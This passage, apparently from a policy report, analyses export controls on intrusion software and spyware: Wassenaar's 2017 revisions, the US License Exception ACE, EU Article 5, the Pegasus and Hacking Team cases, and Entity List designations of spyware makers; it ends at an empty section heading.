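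The documented cases came from countries that had already adopted the controls. Grant Willcox, an undergraduate at Northumbria University in England, wrote his dissertation on ways around a free Microsoft tool that makes software flaws harder to exploit. He published it without several pages describing proof-of-concept exploits. In The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015), he blamed both the Wassenaar Arrangement and his university's ethics board. iTnews appears to have covered the same case. EFF did not believe the controls required the cuts, and thought the board had made them because the exploits might fall within the definition. EFF called this one example "among many," but Threatpost, a security news site, described Willcox's work as one of the few publicly reported casualties.

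The other case involved Pwn2Own, a hacking contest where researchers win prizes for breaking into popular products through unknown flaws, which the organizers then report to the makers. In September 2015, Hewlett-Packard announced that its Zero Day Initiative would not hold the contest at a security conference in Tokyo that November. It cited the complexity of getting import and export licenses in real time in Wassenaar countries. According to Lemos, the company was worried about Japan's version of the controls. By then BIS had withdrawn its own draft.

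Two cases are too few to show how much research the controls suppressed, especially since people who quietly drop a project leave no record. In both cases, though, an institution gave up an activity that no official had forbidden, whether a university ethics board or a large company with export lawyers made the decision.

### Controls aimed at the buyer or the purpose

Few of the critics wanted the spyware trade left unregulated. Many proposed that BIS focus less on the software and more on who was buying it and why.

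Anderson and the groups set out the fullest plan. Under it, BIS would restore the exemption for widely sold software and create an exception, or a simple authorization, for defensive use by nongovernmental customers. BIS would control know-how for developing exploits only when the recipient was a government or the purpose was military or police work. For products that still needed a license, officials would examine both the buyer's record and the seller's advertising, since companies that sell to intelligence agencies promote their products differently from those that sell to corporate security teams. Buyers with a history of human rights violations would face a presumption of denial whatever their country, and friendly governments would lose their favorable treatment.

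The groups recognized that whether the recipient was a government was an imperfect test. Many countries have public computer emergency teams that collect reports of flaws and help get them fixed, so a rule against sending exploit details to governments would interfere with their work. But a state can order such a team to pass what it learns to an intelligence agency. The groups therefore wanted BIS to consider the end use as well as the end user. They also noted that BIS's definition of a government end user left out telephone and internet companies, although FinFisher's equipment had been found in Turkmenistan's telephone network.

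Privacy International suggested a knowledge test, under which an exporter would need a license only if it knew that a government might use the product to monitor people's devices for intelligence or law enforcement. The group admitted that the test would be hard to enforce but expected it to work reasonably well, because most makers of surveillance technology sold openly and exclusively to governments. It also asked BIS to consider a developer's motive, so that a researcher could send a government agency proof of a flaw in the agency's own website. BIS already had a model in an exception that allowed exports of some listed items to civilian users in selected countries for civilian purposes.

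Chris Soghoian, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union who commented in a personal capacity, wanted BIS to go further than Wassenaar. He urged it to control exploits themselves when companies marketed them to governments for surveillance, and to deny by default any license to sell surveillance products to governments. Since brokers could easily resell such products, he wanted exporters to identify the final user. The joint comment listed warning signs that exporters could watch for after a sale, such as requests for software updates from an unexpected country or trainees whose backgrounds did not fit the stated buyer. Netragard, one of the companies in the leaked emails, admitted that it had not known who was using the exploits it sold and called for guidelines on who could responsibly buy them.

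Rapid7, the maker of Metasploit, preferred to keep a product test but change its criteria. The commercial versions of Metasploit had safeguards against misuse and contained only attack methods that were already public. Rapid7 proposed that BIS list such features and exempt products that had them, or at least license those products more leniently. That would have given companies a reason to build in safeguards, and officials could have checked for them without judging anyone's intentions.

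EFF thought a rule limited to particular end uses or end users would be more likely to survive in court. It argued that the draft rule would restrain speech in advance and was too vague to carry criminal penalties. In 1999, EFF had persuaded a federal appeals court that controls on encryption source code raised serious questions of free speech.

These proposals would have spared most of the researchers in the critics' examples, but they would also have let some dangerous buyers through. A private criminal who claimed to be a penetration tester would have fit the exception for defensive use outside government, and a spy agency could have bought through a private contractor. Anderson and the groups openly accepted the risk from criminals. They advised BIS not to use export controls against every digital threat from international criminals, which the government had other laws to address.

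### Withdrawal and renegotiation

BIS withdrew the draft in late July 2015, less than two weeks after the comment period closed. Congress also called senior officials to testify, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Cybersecurity community beware: US finally enacts intrusion software rule*.

The critics disagreed about what should happen next. Anderson and the groups believed that BIS could solve the problems through exceptions and clearer guidance, without changing the Wassenaar text, and asked for a second draft. Martin and Willis argued that the only way to fix the scope of the controls was to change them at Wassenaar's annual meeting that December. BIS had said in the FAQ that the United States had agreed to control the items on the Wassenaar lists but could choose its own license requirements and exceptions. BIS was therefore free to drop the presumption of denial, restore the exemption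 for widely sold software and exempt colleagues within a company. It had much less freedom to change the definition and the entry on technology, and changes it made alone would not have helped researchers in Britain or Japan.

The government did what Google had recommended, though it took longer than Google had hoped. BIS suspended the 2015 proposal and renegotiated the Wassenaar lists, securing changes in 2017, as the law firm Hogan Lovells recounted in *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items and related guidance* (2021).

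## The 2017 revisions and the US exception for cybersecurity exports

In March 2016 Penny Pritzker, the US commerce secretary, wrote that the US delegation would seek to remove the entries on intrusion software at that year's Wassenaar meetings, as Hinck recounted in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018). The other members kept the entries but agreed to narrow them. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three significant changes: the members rewrote the hardware and software entries around the phrase "command and control," excluded technology exchanged to fix flaws or respond to attacks, and excluded basic software updates.

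The new opening words of 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 predate December 2017, the date BIS and Hinck give for all of the revisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's summary of its 2016 changes lists them, and the British official John King showed them on his Wassenaar Arrangement slides in July 2017. The summary for December 2017 lists only new notes to 4.D.4 and 4.E.1. The 2016 talks therefore seem to have produced part of what the US delegation wanted, although Hinck describes them as a failure for the delegation.

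### From communication to command and control

The 2013 entries covered products for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. The revised entries cover products for its "generation, command and control, or delivery." Command and control is the security industry's term for directing a program on someone else's device, usually from a server that also receives the data the program gathers.

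This change addressed the complaint that the entries covered defensive products that merely exchange data with malicious code. A malware sandbox usually only monitors the virus inside it. The control server that FinFisher sold remains on the list because it sends commands to the spyware.

The members kept the words "generation" and "delivery," so the change did little to help makers of exploit generators and penetration-testing frameworks. King still listed penetration-testing software as controlled under the new wording. The definition of intrusion software also did not change, and Hinck doubted that the revisions had addressed the objection that this definition could cover legitimate security tools.

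### An exemption for an activity

Researchers had also objected that they might need a license to explain a flaw to the foreign company that had to fix it. Under a new note, the controls on technology in 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response.'" Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analyzing it with, "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation," to resolve the flaw. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with such individuals or organizations to address the incident.

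Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who joined the talks as a technical expert, made the case for the change in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill. She wrote that under the 2013 text, export paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack like the WannaCry worm by days or weeks.

The note added an end-use test to an item control. The entry still describes a kind of technical knowledge, but the same document can be on or off the list depending on why someone sends it and who receives it. BIS acknowledges in its 2022 FAQ that the exclusions depend on "the end use and the end user." Its examples of eligible recipients include network administrators, software developers, incident response teams and bug bounty organizers. The control therefore does not apply when a researcher sends a full explanation of an exploit to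 the software's maker, but it does apply if she sends it to a colleague who studies such flaws and has no part in fixing this one.

The note covers only technology, so it does not apply to software under 4.D.4. That entry can cover the command-and-control software that Moussouris said defenders share while they take down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A defender in a Wassenaar country could therefore still need a license to send this software unless national law provides an exception.

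### Updates and the owner's consent

Critics had also feared that the entries would cover ordinary maintenance. The new note to 4.D.4 excludes software designed for and limited to providing updates. To qualify, the software must operate only with the authorization of the receiving system's owner or administrator, and the updated program must not be intrusion software or a product controlled under 4.D.4. A spyware company therefore cannot avoid the controls by labeling its installer an updater.

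The condition about authorization made the owner's consent part of the software entry. Consent would distinguish a penetration test from a break-in equally well, but the members did not extend the condition to testing tools. The United States later did so through its own license exception.

### Before the exception applies

BIS issued the revised controls in an interim rule in October 2021, almost four years after Wassenaar finished the changes. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, and BIS amended it on May 26. The rule added the entries to the Commerce Control List and created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets exporters send most of the newly listed items to most places without an individual license.

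Many items do not need ACE. Published software and technology are outside the EAR, the control list does not include exploits themselves, and Wassenaar's note exempts technology for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Products with usable encryption stay under the older encryption controls. BIS says commercial penetration-testing software typically contains such encryption, so License Exception ENC still governs many of these tools, which it would not have done under the 2015 draft. BIS also no longer expects to see how exploits work, and says it would not ask a company for the technical details of a zero-day.

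### The tests in ACE

ACE relies on BIS's country groups. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain embargoed countries and state sponsors of terrorism. Group D consists of five lists, covering countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4), and countries under a US arms embargo (D:5). A country can be on several lists. China is on both D:1 and D:5, while France and Japan are on none.

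The text in force in August 2026, in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, can be read as five steps.

1. **Destination.** An exporter cannot use ACE to send anything to a country in E:1 or E:2.

2. **Government recipients.** An exporter generally cannot use ACE for a "government end user" of any Group D country. The term means a "department, agency, or entity that provides any governmental function or service," and it includes people acting on that body's behalf.

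3. **Favored recipients.** A private recipient in a D:1 or D:5 country qualifies for items related to intrusion software if it is a US company's subsidiary, a provider of banking or other financial services, an insurer, or a civil health or medical institution. Private recipients in all other countries outside Group E go straight to the last step.

4. **Permitted activities.** Other private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries qualify only for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. This covers software and equipment as well as technology, so it fills the gap in Wassenaar's note for private defenders.

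5. **Known misuse.** Nobody may use ACE who "knows" or has "reason to know" that the item will affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator."

Government recipients can pass the second step in only two cases, both limited to Group D countries that are also in Group A:6. In 2022 these were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national incident response teams may receive cybersecurity items for defensive work and investigations. Their police and courts may receive "digital artifacts," the traces of an attack on a computer system, to investigate an attack on a favored recipient.

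ACE also covers deemed exports, which were one of the main grievances in 2015. Its limits on private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries do not apply to deemed exports. A Chinese graduate student at an American university can therefore work with controlled source code without a license, unless she is acting for her government or the university has reason to know of a planned misuse. The exception does not cover an Iranian student, because its bar on Group E countries also applies to their nationals.

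The last step depends on whether the system's owner has consented. Police who hack a suspect's phone under a court order have legal authority but not the owner's authorization. Read literally, the bar therefore applies to a company that sells spyware to any police force, even in a friendly country, because the company knows what its product is for. The company would have to apply for a license, and officials could then look at the buyer. A firm that sells a similar tool to a security team for testing the team's own network would pass this step.

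### Three exports

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a French company's software and sends the company working exploit code with a full account of how it defeats the program's protections. BIS addresses a nearly identical case in its FAQ. The exploit code is not on the control list, and Wassenaar's exclusion for vulnerability disclosure covers the account, so she does not need License Exception ACE. It no longer matters whether anyone plans to publish the details.

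If she sends the same account to a French researcher who has no role in fixing the flaw, the exclusion doesn't apply and she has to rely on ACE. France is in neither Group D nor Group E and the recipient is private, so only the test for known misuse remains. If the recipient is a broker who sells exploits to spyware companies, she probably can't use ACE to send the written account. But she could still send the broker the working code, which no entry controls, unless another rule applies, such as the Entity List or the separate controls on military items. The revisions left in place this gap, which human rights groups had pointed out in 2015.

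In the next example, an American firm wants to sell a penetration-testing tool without encryption to a bank's office in Asia. If the office is in Tokyo, the firm needs no license because the bank is a private recipient outside Group D. If the office is in Shanghai, the firm still needs no license because the bank is a favored recipient, as a provider of banking services. A hotel chain in Shanghai would not be favored and would have to qualify through a permitted activity. BIS says that exercises to find and repair flaws could qualify, but that a customer's general wish to improve its security is not enough. The two can be hard to tell apart because customers usually buy such a tool to find and repair flaws.

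The administrator at an American corporation's foreign subsidiary in Iván Arce's 2015 example would now also be a favored recipient, even in China. A consultant who takes a testing tool to a client on a laptop can often use another exception, for tools of the trade.

If the firm wants to sell the same tool to a police agency in China, the second step stops the sale because the agency is a government end user of a Group D country. The firm must apply for a license, even if the police only want to test their own computers. It would also need a license to send the agency software for reporting or repairing a flaw, because ACE permits those activities only for private recipients. Wassenaar's exclusion for technology does apply to governments, so the firm could explain a flaw to the agency that had to repair it. But it would need a license to send the agency a controlled tool to check whether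 the repair had worked.

A dishonest buyer would do best to pose as a private security company in a country outside Group D, because such a buyer passes the first four steps automatically and may pass the last with a convincing story.

### What commenters disputed, and what BIS changed

BIS received almost 300 comments on its 2015 draft. It received 12 on the interim rule and published its replies with the final rule in the Federal Register (2022).

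Several commenters called the definition of a government end user vague, and BIS added examples. They include police at every level, government research institutes, and utilities and transport companies over which a government has enough control. The threshold is 25 percent of the voting securities or the power to appoint most of the board. Telephone and internet companies count as utilities, so the definition now includes those that meet the threshold. BIS's earlier definition had left them out.

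The list also covers public libraries, weather services and state universities, which few people would associate with surveillance. BIS excluded favored recipients from the definition of a government end user, so a public hospital in a Group D country is not one, although a public library is. The same exclusion seems to let a Chinese state-owned bank receive a testing tool without a license, while a Taiwanese ministry would need one because Taiwan is in D:3. A central bank's status is less clear, because BIS lists "currency and monetary authorities" among the more sensitive government bodies, but a central bank may also provide banking services.

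One company objected that the rule on people who act on a government's behalf would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters, because exporters would have to check each person's government ties before talking to them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this but kept the rule, since a Group D government could otherwise obtain the items through a proxy. In an example from BIS's FAQ, an American security professional plans to train the incident response staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country. ACE covers the training, but if the partner also invites a few government officials and their outside consultants, the trainer needs a license.

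Other commenters thought the definitions of disclosure and incident response were too narrow, because researchers also share information to prevent attacks or without a particular fix in mind. BIS kept the definitions, replying that much of the information that concerned the commenters, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics or lists of vulnerable products, was not controlled. That answer was fair for general warnings but weaker for detailed exploit techniques, which can be controlled technology. ACE reduces the harm by letting researchers send such details to colleagues outside government in most countries. But it applies only to American export controls and does not cover exports from Britain or Japan under those countries' rules.

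Commenters also asked when a seller would have "reason to know" that a customer planned unauthorized surveillance. BIS said the phrase meant the same as "knowledge" elsewhere in the EAR. It declined to write guidance for the security industry and referred exporters to its general "Know Your Customer" advice.

BIS also corrected a mistake in the interim text, which had allowed exporters to send any cybersecurity item to police and courts in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan for investigations, and digital artifacts to anyone there. BIS had meant to allow only digital artifacts, and only to police and courts. Between March 7 and May 26, 2022, an American firm could therefore have sent an intrusion tool to the Israeli police for an investigation without a license, as long as it had no reason to know of an unauthorized use.

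### The matching limit on encryption

The interim rule had another weakness. A product with usable encryption falls under License Exception ENC, which did not bar exports for known misuse. A seller could have added encryption to an intrusion tool and exported it under ENC, even to a customer it knew was planning break-ins.

The final rule closed that route by adding the same restriction to License Exception ENC, where it covers code-breaking products, network penetration tools and the more advanced vulnerability scanners. A firm that sells such a scanner now has to consider what it knows about the customer's plans, even after BIS has reviewed the product.

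But BIS copied only this one test. Under ENC, a private company in China can generally receive an encrypted penetration tool after the thirty-day review, even if it is not a favored recipient. The hotel chain in Shanghai could therefore buy the encrypted version without a license and without showing that it had a flaw to repair. Encryption can also make sales to governments harder. A seller can export the unencrypted tool under ACE to a ministry in a country that is neither in Group D nor on ENC's list of favored countries, but needs a license to export the encrypted version.

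### The expected number of licenses

BIS forecast that the 2021 rule would add 170 license applications a year. Google had expected to need thousands by itself under the 2015 draft. The difference comes largely from the exceptions that BIS refused in 2015 and granted in 2021.

BIS based the forecast on little data. According to BIS, 120 of the 170 applications correspond to shipments to D:1 or D:5 countries in 2020 under entries that already existed. BIS had no export records for the new entries, so it started from the value of all American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services, estimated how much of it was subject to license requirements, and divided that amount by an average shipment value of $40,000. It then assumed that 0.6 percent of the resulting shipments (1,010) would qualify for ACE and that 0.03 percent (50) would need a license. BIS did not explain how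 it chose those percentages.

BIS estimated the yearly cost at $2,520, based on 29.6 minutes per application and $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and BIS replied that nobody had supplied data for a better estimate. The figure covers only the time spent filling in applications, not the wait for a decision or the hours a company may spend working out that it does not need a license.

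Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for "Cybersecurity Items"* (2022) expected little effect on most firms' daily business, but warned that working through the requirements could cause costly delays, particularly for a company that had just suffered an attack. The eCFR shows no amendment to ACE between May 2022 and August 2026.

License figures would show only part of the rule's effect. Exporters who rely on ACE do not apply to BIS for a license, so a count of applications would leave out both the researchers whom the exception spared from applying and any dangerous buyers who used it.

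## Spyware sold on conditions of use

Because License Exception ACE does not cover sales of spyware to a police force, American officials have to judge whether the force will hack criminals or the government's critics. Israel and the EU countries, where many spyware companies are based, face the same question and have often relied on the buyer's promise about how it will use the spyware.

### How an end-use promise works

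The promise usually takes the form of an end-use certificate, in which the buyer states what it will use a product for. The seller attaches the signed certificate to the license application, and officials compare it with what they know about the buyer. If they approve the sale, they can limit how the buyer uses the product or who operates it. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, call such limits post-shipment controls. Someone then has to check whether the buyer kept its promise.

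In the EU, whether an exporter needs an end-use statement depends on the type of license. Under Regulation 2021/821 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), an individual license covers one exporter and one end user, and normally requires a statement, although officials can waive it. A global license lets one exporter sell a type of product to several end users or countries, and officials may ask for a statement "if appropriate." They can suspend or revoke either kind of license. When deciding on an application, they must consider the intended use and the risk that the product will be diverted to someone else.

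An inspector can visit a factory to check whether the buyer has diverted a machine tool. Misuse of spyware is harder to see because the same officers can run the same program in the same building and enter a journalist's phone number instead of a drug trafficker's. To detect this, an inspector would need the list of targets, which a police force will want to keep secret even when its investigations are lawful.

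### Pegasus and Israel's declaration

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over a phone. Israel's Defense Ministry licenses the export of such programs and says it does so only for governments and only for investigating and preventing terrorism and crime, according to WorldECR's *States must sign new Israeli spyware end-user declaration*. The policy combines an end-user test with an end-use test. The end-user test is meant to keep Pegasus from private criminals, but it does not help when an approved government misuses the program.

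In July 2021, news organizations began to report that governments had used Pegasus against dozens of journalists and human rights activists. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) summarizes two of the cases that researchers have since documented. In Armenia, security researchers found that someone had used Pegasus to hack journalists, activists, academics and a UN worker. They reported "substantial" evidence that the customer was Azerbaijan, which was in conflict with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, and have reportedly targeted thousands of people.

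Evidence that a phone was infected is usually stronger than evidence of who infected it. Traces on a phone can reveal Pegasus without identifying the customer. The researchers in the Armenian case relied partly on servers linked to Azerbaijan. Citizen Lab, which also investigated, concluded only that Azerbaijan was the likely operator.

Misuse extended beyond authoritarian states. A European Parliament committee that investigated Pegasus and similar spyware reported in 2023 that some EU governments had used it "for purely political purposes," including against critics of the parties in power. A licensing officer who looked only at a country's general reputation might have approved those sales.

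Technology companies have also gone to court. In December 2024, a US judge held NSO Group liable for hacks that targeted 1,400 devices belonging to WhatsApp users, a ruling that Bromley and Maletta cite. But the case was about how NSO Group's software got into the devices, not whether its customers had good reason to investigate the owners, so some of the owners may have been legitimate suspects.

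Israel tightened its declaration on December 6, 2021, a month after the United States put NSO Group on the Entity List. A state buying a cyber or intelligence system now had to sign the new version, which defined the permitted purposes more closely, before the ministry would issue an export license. According to Israel Hayom's *Israel seeks to further tighten guidelines on cyber tech exports* (2021), the listed terrorist acts included attacks on people and public facilities and the seizure of aircraft. Under an appendix, expressing an opinion or criticizing the state "shall not, in and of itself, constitute a terrorist act," as Janes' *Israel tightens regulations around cyber exports* reported.

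Without that sentence, a government that calls its critics terrorists could have signed a promise to fight terrorism and believed, or pretended to believe, that it was keeping it. The words "in and of itself" still leave some room for this excuse, because the government can also accuse a critic of something else.

The ministry also warned that a buyer that broke the agreement could lose its license and have its system shut down, according to DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021). Most exporters of physical goods have no sanction this strong, since they cannot switch off a machine tool from another country. But the ministry can impose these penalties only if it learns of the breach, and a clearer definition of terrorism does not help it find out whose phones the buyer is hacking.

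### Hacking Team's license

Because of concerns about human rights, Italy's economic development ministry first required Hacking Team to apply for an individual license for every export. The company warned its contacts in the government and the security agencies that the requirement could destroy it, according to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*. The EU's new entries on intrusion software took effect in January 2015, and in April the ministry gave Hacking Team a global license.

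Campaigners had wanted those entries to restrict spyware, but Italy then gave the company a looser license than it had before. The new license let it sell to 46 countries without further approval. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among them.

Italy could have known about some of the risks. In 2012, researchers found that the United Arab Emirates had used Hacking Team's spyware against Ahmed Mansoor, a prominent activist who later received a 15-year prison sentence. In 2014, Human Rights Watch published evidence that Ethiopia's government was using it against journalists and opposition members living abroad. The global license did not require a license officer to review each sale. An officer reviewing a new sale to Ethiopia would have had a reason to refuse it, or at least to ask what had happened to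 the last system.

In July 2015, an intruder leaked Hacking Team's documents, including more than a million emails. Privacy International wrote in a statement republished by IFEX (2016) that the company had sold to some of the world's most authoritarian states. Several of the governments that critics objected to were in countries on the list that Italy had approved three months before the leak, so the trade had not escaped the licensing system altogether.

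The ministry revoked the global license at the end of March 2016, almost nine months after the leak and two years before the license was due to expire. It cited changing political conditions in some destination countries, according to *Hacking Team* (2016), a translated Italian newspaper report. That explanation fits Ethiopia poorly, because the evidence of abuse there predated the license.

Hacking Team could stay in business after Italy revoked its global export license. It could still sell within the EU without permission and apply for individual licenses to sell elsewhere, as Security Affairs' *Italian Government revoked Hacking Team’s global export license* explained. The EU still does not generally require a license to send spyware from one member state to another, even though the Parliament's committee found misuse inside the EU. For sales outside the EU, the revocation let officials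 examine each buyer again, but they still had no direct way to observe what existing customers were doing.

### Article 5 of the EU regulation

The EU's 2021 regulation includes an end-use control specifically for surveillance products. Under Article 5, an exporter may need a license for a "cyber-surveillance item" that is not on the EU's control list if the buyer intends to use it for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Cyber-surveillance items are products specially designed to watch people covertly by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems.

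The control has two main triggers, with different standards of proof. National officials can require a license by informing the exporter that the items "are or may be intended" for such a use. An exporter that is itself "aware" that the items "are intended" for such a use must notify the officials, who then decide whether to require a license. A member state can also pass a law that requires a license when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

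Suppose a foreign interior ministry wants to buy software that a European company designed for secretly tracing people through stored phone data. If the ministry writes in its emails that it plans to identify and jail people who attended a peaceful protest, the company is aware of the purpose and must notify officials. If the company knows only that the ministry has jailed protesters in the past, it should investigate, but it may not have to notify anyone. In either case, officials with intelligence about the ministry's plans could require a license.

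In October 2024 the European Commission published guidelines on these duties, which also appeared as the Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024). They define awareness as "positive knowledge of the intended misuse." A possibility of misuse is not enough, nor is a theoretical risk with no basis in the facts of the case. It is unclear whether an exporter that believes abuse is very likely but has no proof would count as aware. It would have knowledge under the American definition, which covers awareness of a high probability.

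Exporters cannot avoid the duty by asking no questions. According to the guidelines, awareness requires them to take steps to assess the risk, and they should look for red flags such as a product marketed for covert surveillance, reports of misuse of a similar product, or a customer with obvious ties to a government with a record of repression. Germany's export control agency goes further and warns that deliberately avoiding knowledge of the risk may count as awareness.

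Human Rights Watch considers this too weak, because a company has to report a risk that could lose it the sale. The guidelines describe due diligence as a requirement but only "encourage" exporters to carry out the specific checks listed. The exporter's interests are a bigger problem than the wording. A company that looks hard for evidence of abuse may learn enough that it has to notify the authorities, while one that does a quick check can more easily say it found nothing definite.

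Another gap is that an end-use control can miss harmful uses of a product that does not meet the technical definition of a cyber-surveillance item. The Swedish company MSAB sells devices that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the definition if the maker did not specially design them for covert surveillance. The phone's owner may know that the police have taken it, so the copying is not necessarily covert. Trade data show that MSAB has exported such devices to India every year since 2023, although Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used them against dissidents.

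Article 5 seems to burden security researchers very little. The regulation treats products used purely for network security as generally free of the risks it addresses, and Article 5 doesn't apply to exporters who have only vague worries, because it requires actual awareness.

Article 5 may also have restricted few abusive buyers. By October 2024, five of the 27 member states had introduced a license requirement based on suspicion. As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta had found no reports that officials had told an exporter to apply for a license under the article or that an exporter had notified officials of a danger. Governments and companies could have handled such cases confidentially.

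### Applications and refusals

The latest figures, for 2024, come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. Of these, 233 were for systems for intercepting telecommunications, 46 for software for monitoring communications, and only 18 for intrusion software. Officials issued 293 licenses and refused 13. The Commission counts listed and unlisted items together, so the figures do not show how many cases arose under Article 5.

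Refusals had been much more common a few years earlier. The figures through 2021 in this table are totals across the product categories in the data Bromley and Maletta compiled from Commission reports. The table leaves out 2018, because they found no refusal figure for that year, and 2022, because they give applications instead of licenses.

| Year | Licenses issued | Refusals |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 192 | 34 |
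| 2019 | 44 | 81 |
| 2020 | 37 | 32 |
| 2021 | 115 | 35 |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 |

Refusals fell from about 65 percent of decisions in 2019 to about 4 percent in 2024. It is unclear from these figures whether officials became more lenient, because the EU added product categories during this period and some member states do not report. Exporters may also have learned which applications would fail and stopped making them.

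Officials issued 16 licenses for intrusion software alone in 2017 and refused 13. This is the best sign in the figures that licensing blocked a substantial share of proposed sales. But some of the applications may have been for advanced penetration-testing tools, so a refusal did not necessarily keep spyware from an abusive government.

The published data also do not show which product went where. Under the Commission's reporting guidelines of January 2024, member states list product types and destinations separately. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that few companies sell such products, and that more detail could identify the companies or reveal commercial secrets. Human Rights Watch then asked all 27 member states for their data, and seven supplied it.

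In two cases the group could match a product to a country. Bulgaria licensed the export of intrusion software, telecommunications interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, and Poland licensed the export of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. Bulgaria's ministry said it had "zero tolerance for abuses" but would not discuss the exports, citing commercial secrecy. Poland's ministry said that several agencies had assessed the risk of human rights violations and found none. Nobody has shown that either buyer misused these systems. But Rwanda's record with Pegasus makes Poland's answer hard to accept, and the answer suggests that a government can carry out the required assessment without giving much weight to the buyer's past conduct.

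The EU's export control regulation requires member states to "take into account" the EU's common rules on arms exports, which call for refusing an export when there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the product for internal repression. An amendment of April 2025 extended those rules to products that might "facilitate" repression. That wording suits spyware better, because spyware typically locates a person whom somebody else then arrests. Human Rights Watch argues that a duty to consider these risks is still too weak to prevent abusive sales. The European Commission began evaluating the whole regulation in June 2026, according to its *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

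### Who can check after delivery

An end-use certificate describes what the buyer intends on the day it signs. A police force may buy spyware to pursue kidnappers and turn it on journalists after an election, without buying anything new or asking anyone for permission. Even if the force was truthful when it signed, the certificate would not protect those journalists.

The buyer has no reason to report itself for breaking the conditions. The seller is more likely to notice a breach because it supplies updates and support, but it depends on the buyer's money. NSO Group has also maintained that its customers operate Pegasus and choose the targets, which would limit what the company can see. Licensing officials do not depend on the buyer's money, but they have no access to the system. Much of the evidence about Pegasus and Hacking Team came from outside researchers who examined victims' phones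 and from an intruder who published Hacking Team's emails.

Bromley and Maletta report that some vendors appear to let customers use spyware through the cloud without downloading it. A vendor that hosts the software could keep logs and cut off an abusive customer at once, much as an AI company can monitor a model on its own servers. But governments have not settled how export controls apply to hosted software, so hosting, which makes checking easiest, could take the sale outside the licensing system.

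Defenders of end-use controls can fairly reply that spyware has lawful uses. The Commission's guidelines recognize that police may need surveillance tools to investigate crime and terrorism. If officials could judge only the software, they would have to approve or refuse every sale of it. A buyer's signed promise about how it will use the software lets officials approve some sales, and gives the seller and the state grounds to act if the buyer breaks that promise.

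Spyware sellers have sometimes acted against customers who misused their products. NSO Group has said that it ended contracts with several customers after investigating misuse, and lost revenue as a result. Those statements show that a seller can give up a paying customer, but outsiders cannot easily tell how many abusive customers it kept. Italy's decision on Hacking Team is better documented, but it ended the company's freedom to sell and did not cut off any particular customer's access.

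Bromley and Maletta also argue that licensing has value even when officials approve a sale. It creates a record of who sold what to whom, and a company that exports without a license can face prosecution. That record would be more useful if outsiders could read it. The UK and Switzerland already publish enough detail to identify licenses for spyware, which casts some doubt on the Commission's view that publishing it would do too much commercial harm.

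A government that loses its supplier can look for another. Bromley and Maletta counted 188 makers of spyware or other surveillance tools in 31 countries. About 68 percent are in states that have committed to using export controls against abusive sales, and the remaining 60 or so are elsewhere.

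## Spyware companies on the US Entity List

The US government has also tried restricting the spyware makers themselves. In November 2021, BIS put four companies on the Entity List: NSO Group and Candiru in Israel, Positive Technologies in Russia, and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy, or COSEINC, in Singapore. In July 2023 it added four companies behind Predator, a competitor of Pegasus. HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List* names them as Intellexa S.A. in Greece, Intellexa Limited in Ireland, Cytrox Holdings in Hungary and Cytrox AD in North Macedonia.

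The Entity List is an end-user control, and here the end user is the spyware company. Listing NSO Group restricts what others may send it, but not its own sales to police forces.

### Getting on and off the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, take part, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021). The committee can add a party by majority vote. It needs "specific and articulable facts," according to the Federal Register's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024), but does not have to show that the party broke any law.

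BIS said it had evidence that NSO Group and Candiru supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers, sometimes outside their own borders. It said it listed Positive Technologies and COSEINC because they "traffic in cyber tools used to gain unauthorized access to information systems."

For all four companies, BIS requires a license for every item subject to the EAR, allows no license exceptions and presumes that it will deny applications. An American researcher can usually send exploit code to a foreign broker without a license. But unpublished exploit code is still subject to the EAR, so she would need a license to send it to NSO Group or any of the other three.

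A listed party can ask the committee in writing to remove it, but the committee must vote unanimously, so a single department can block removal. BIS listed the Canadian company Sandvine in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its network equipment for censorship, and removed it that October after the company began to withdraw from dozens of undemocratic countries. A listing can therefore change how a company chooses its customers, at least if the company values American supplies more than the business it gives up.

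### What a listing leaves alone

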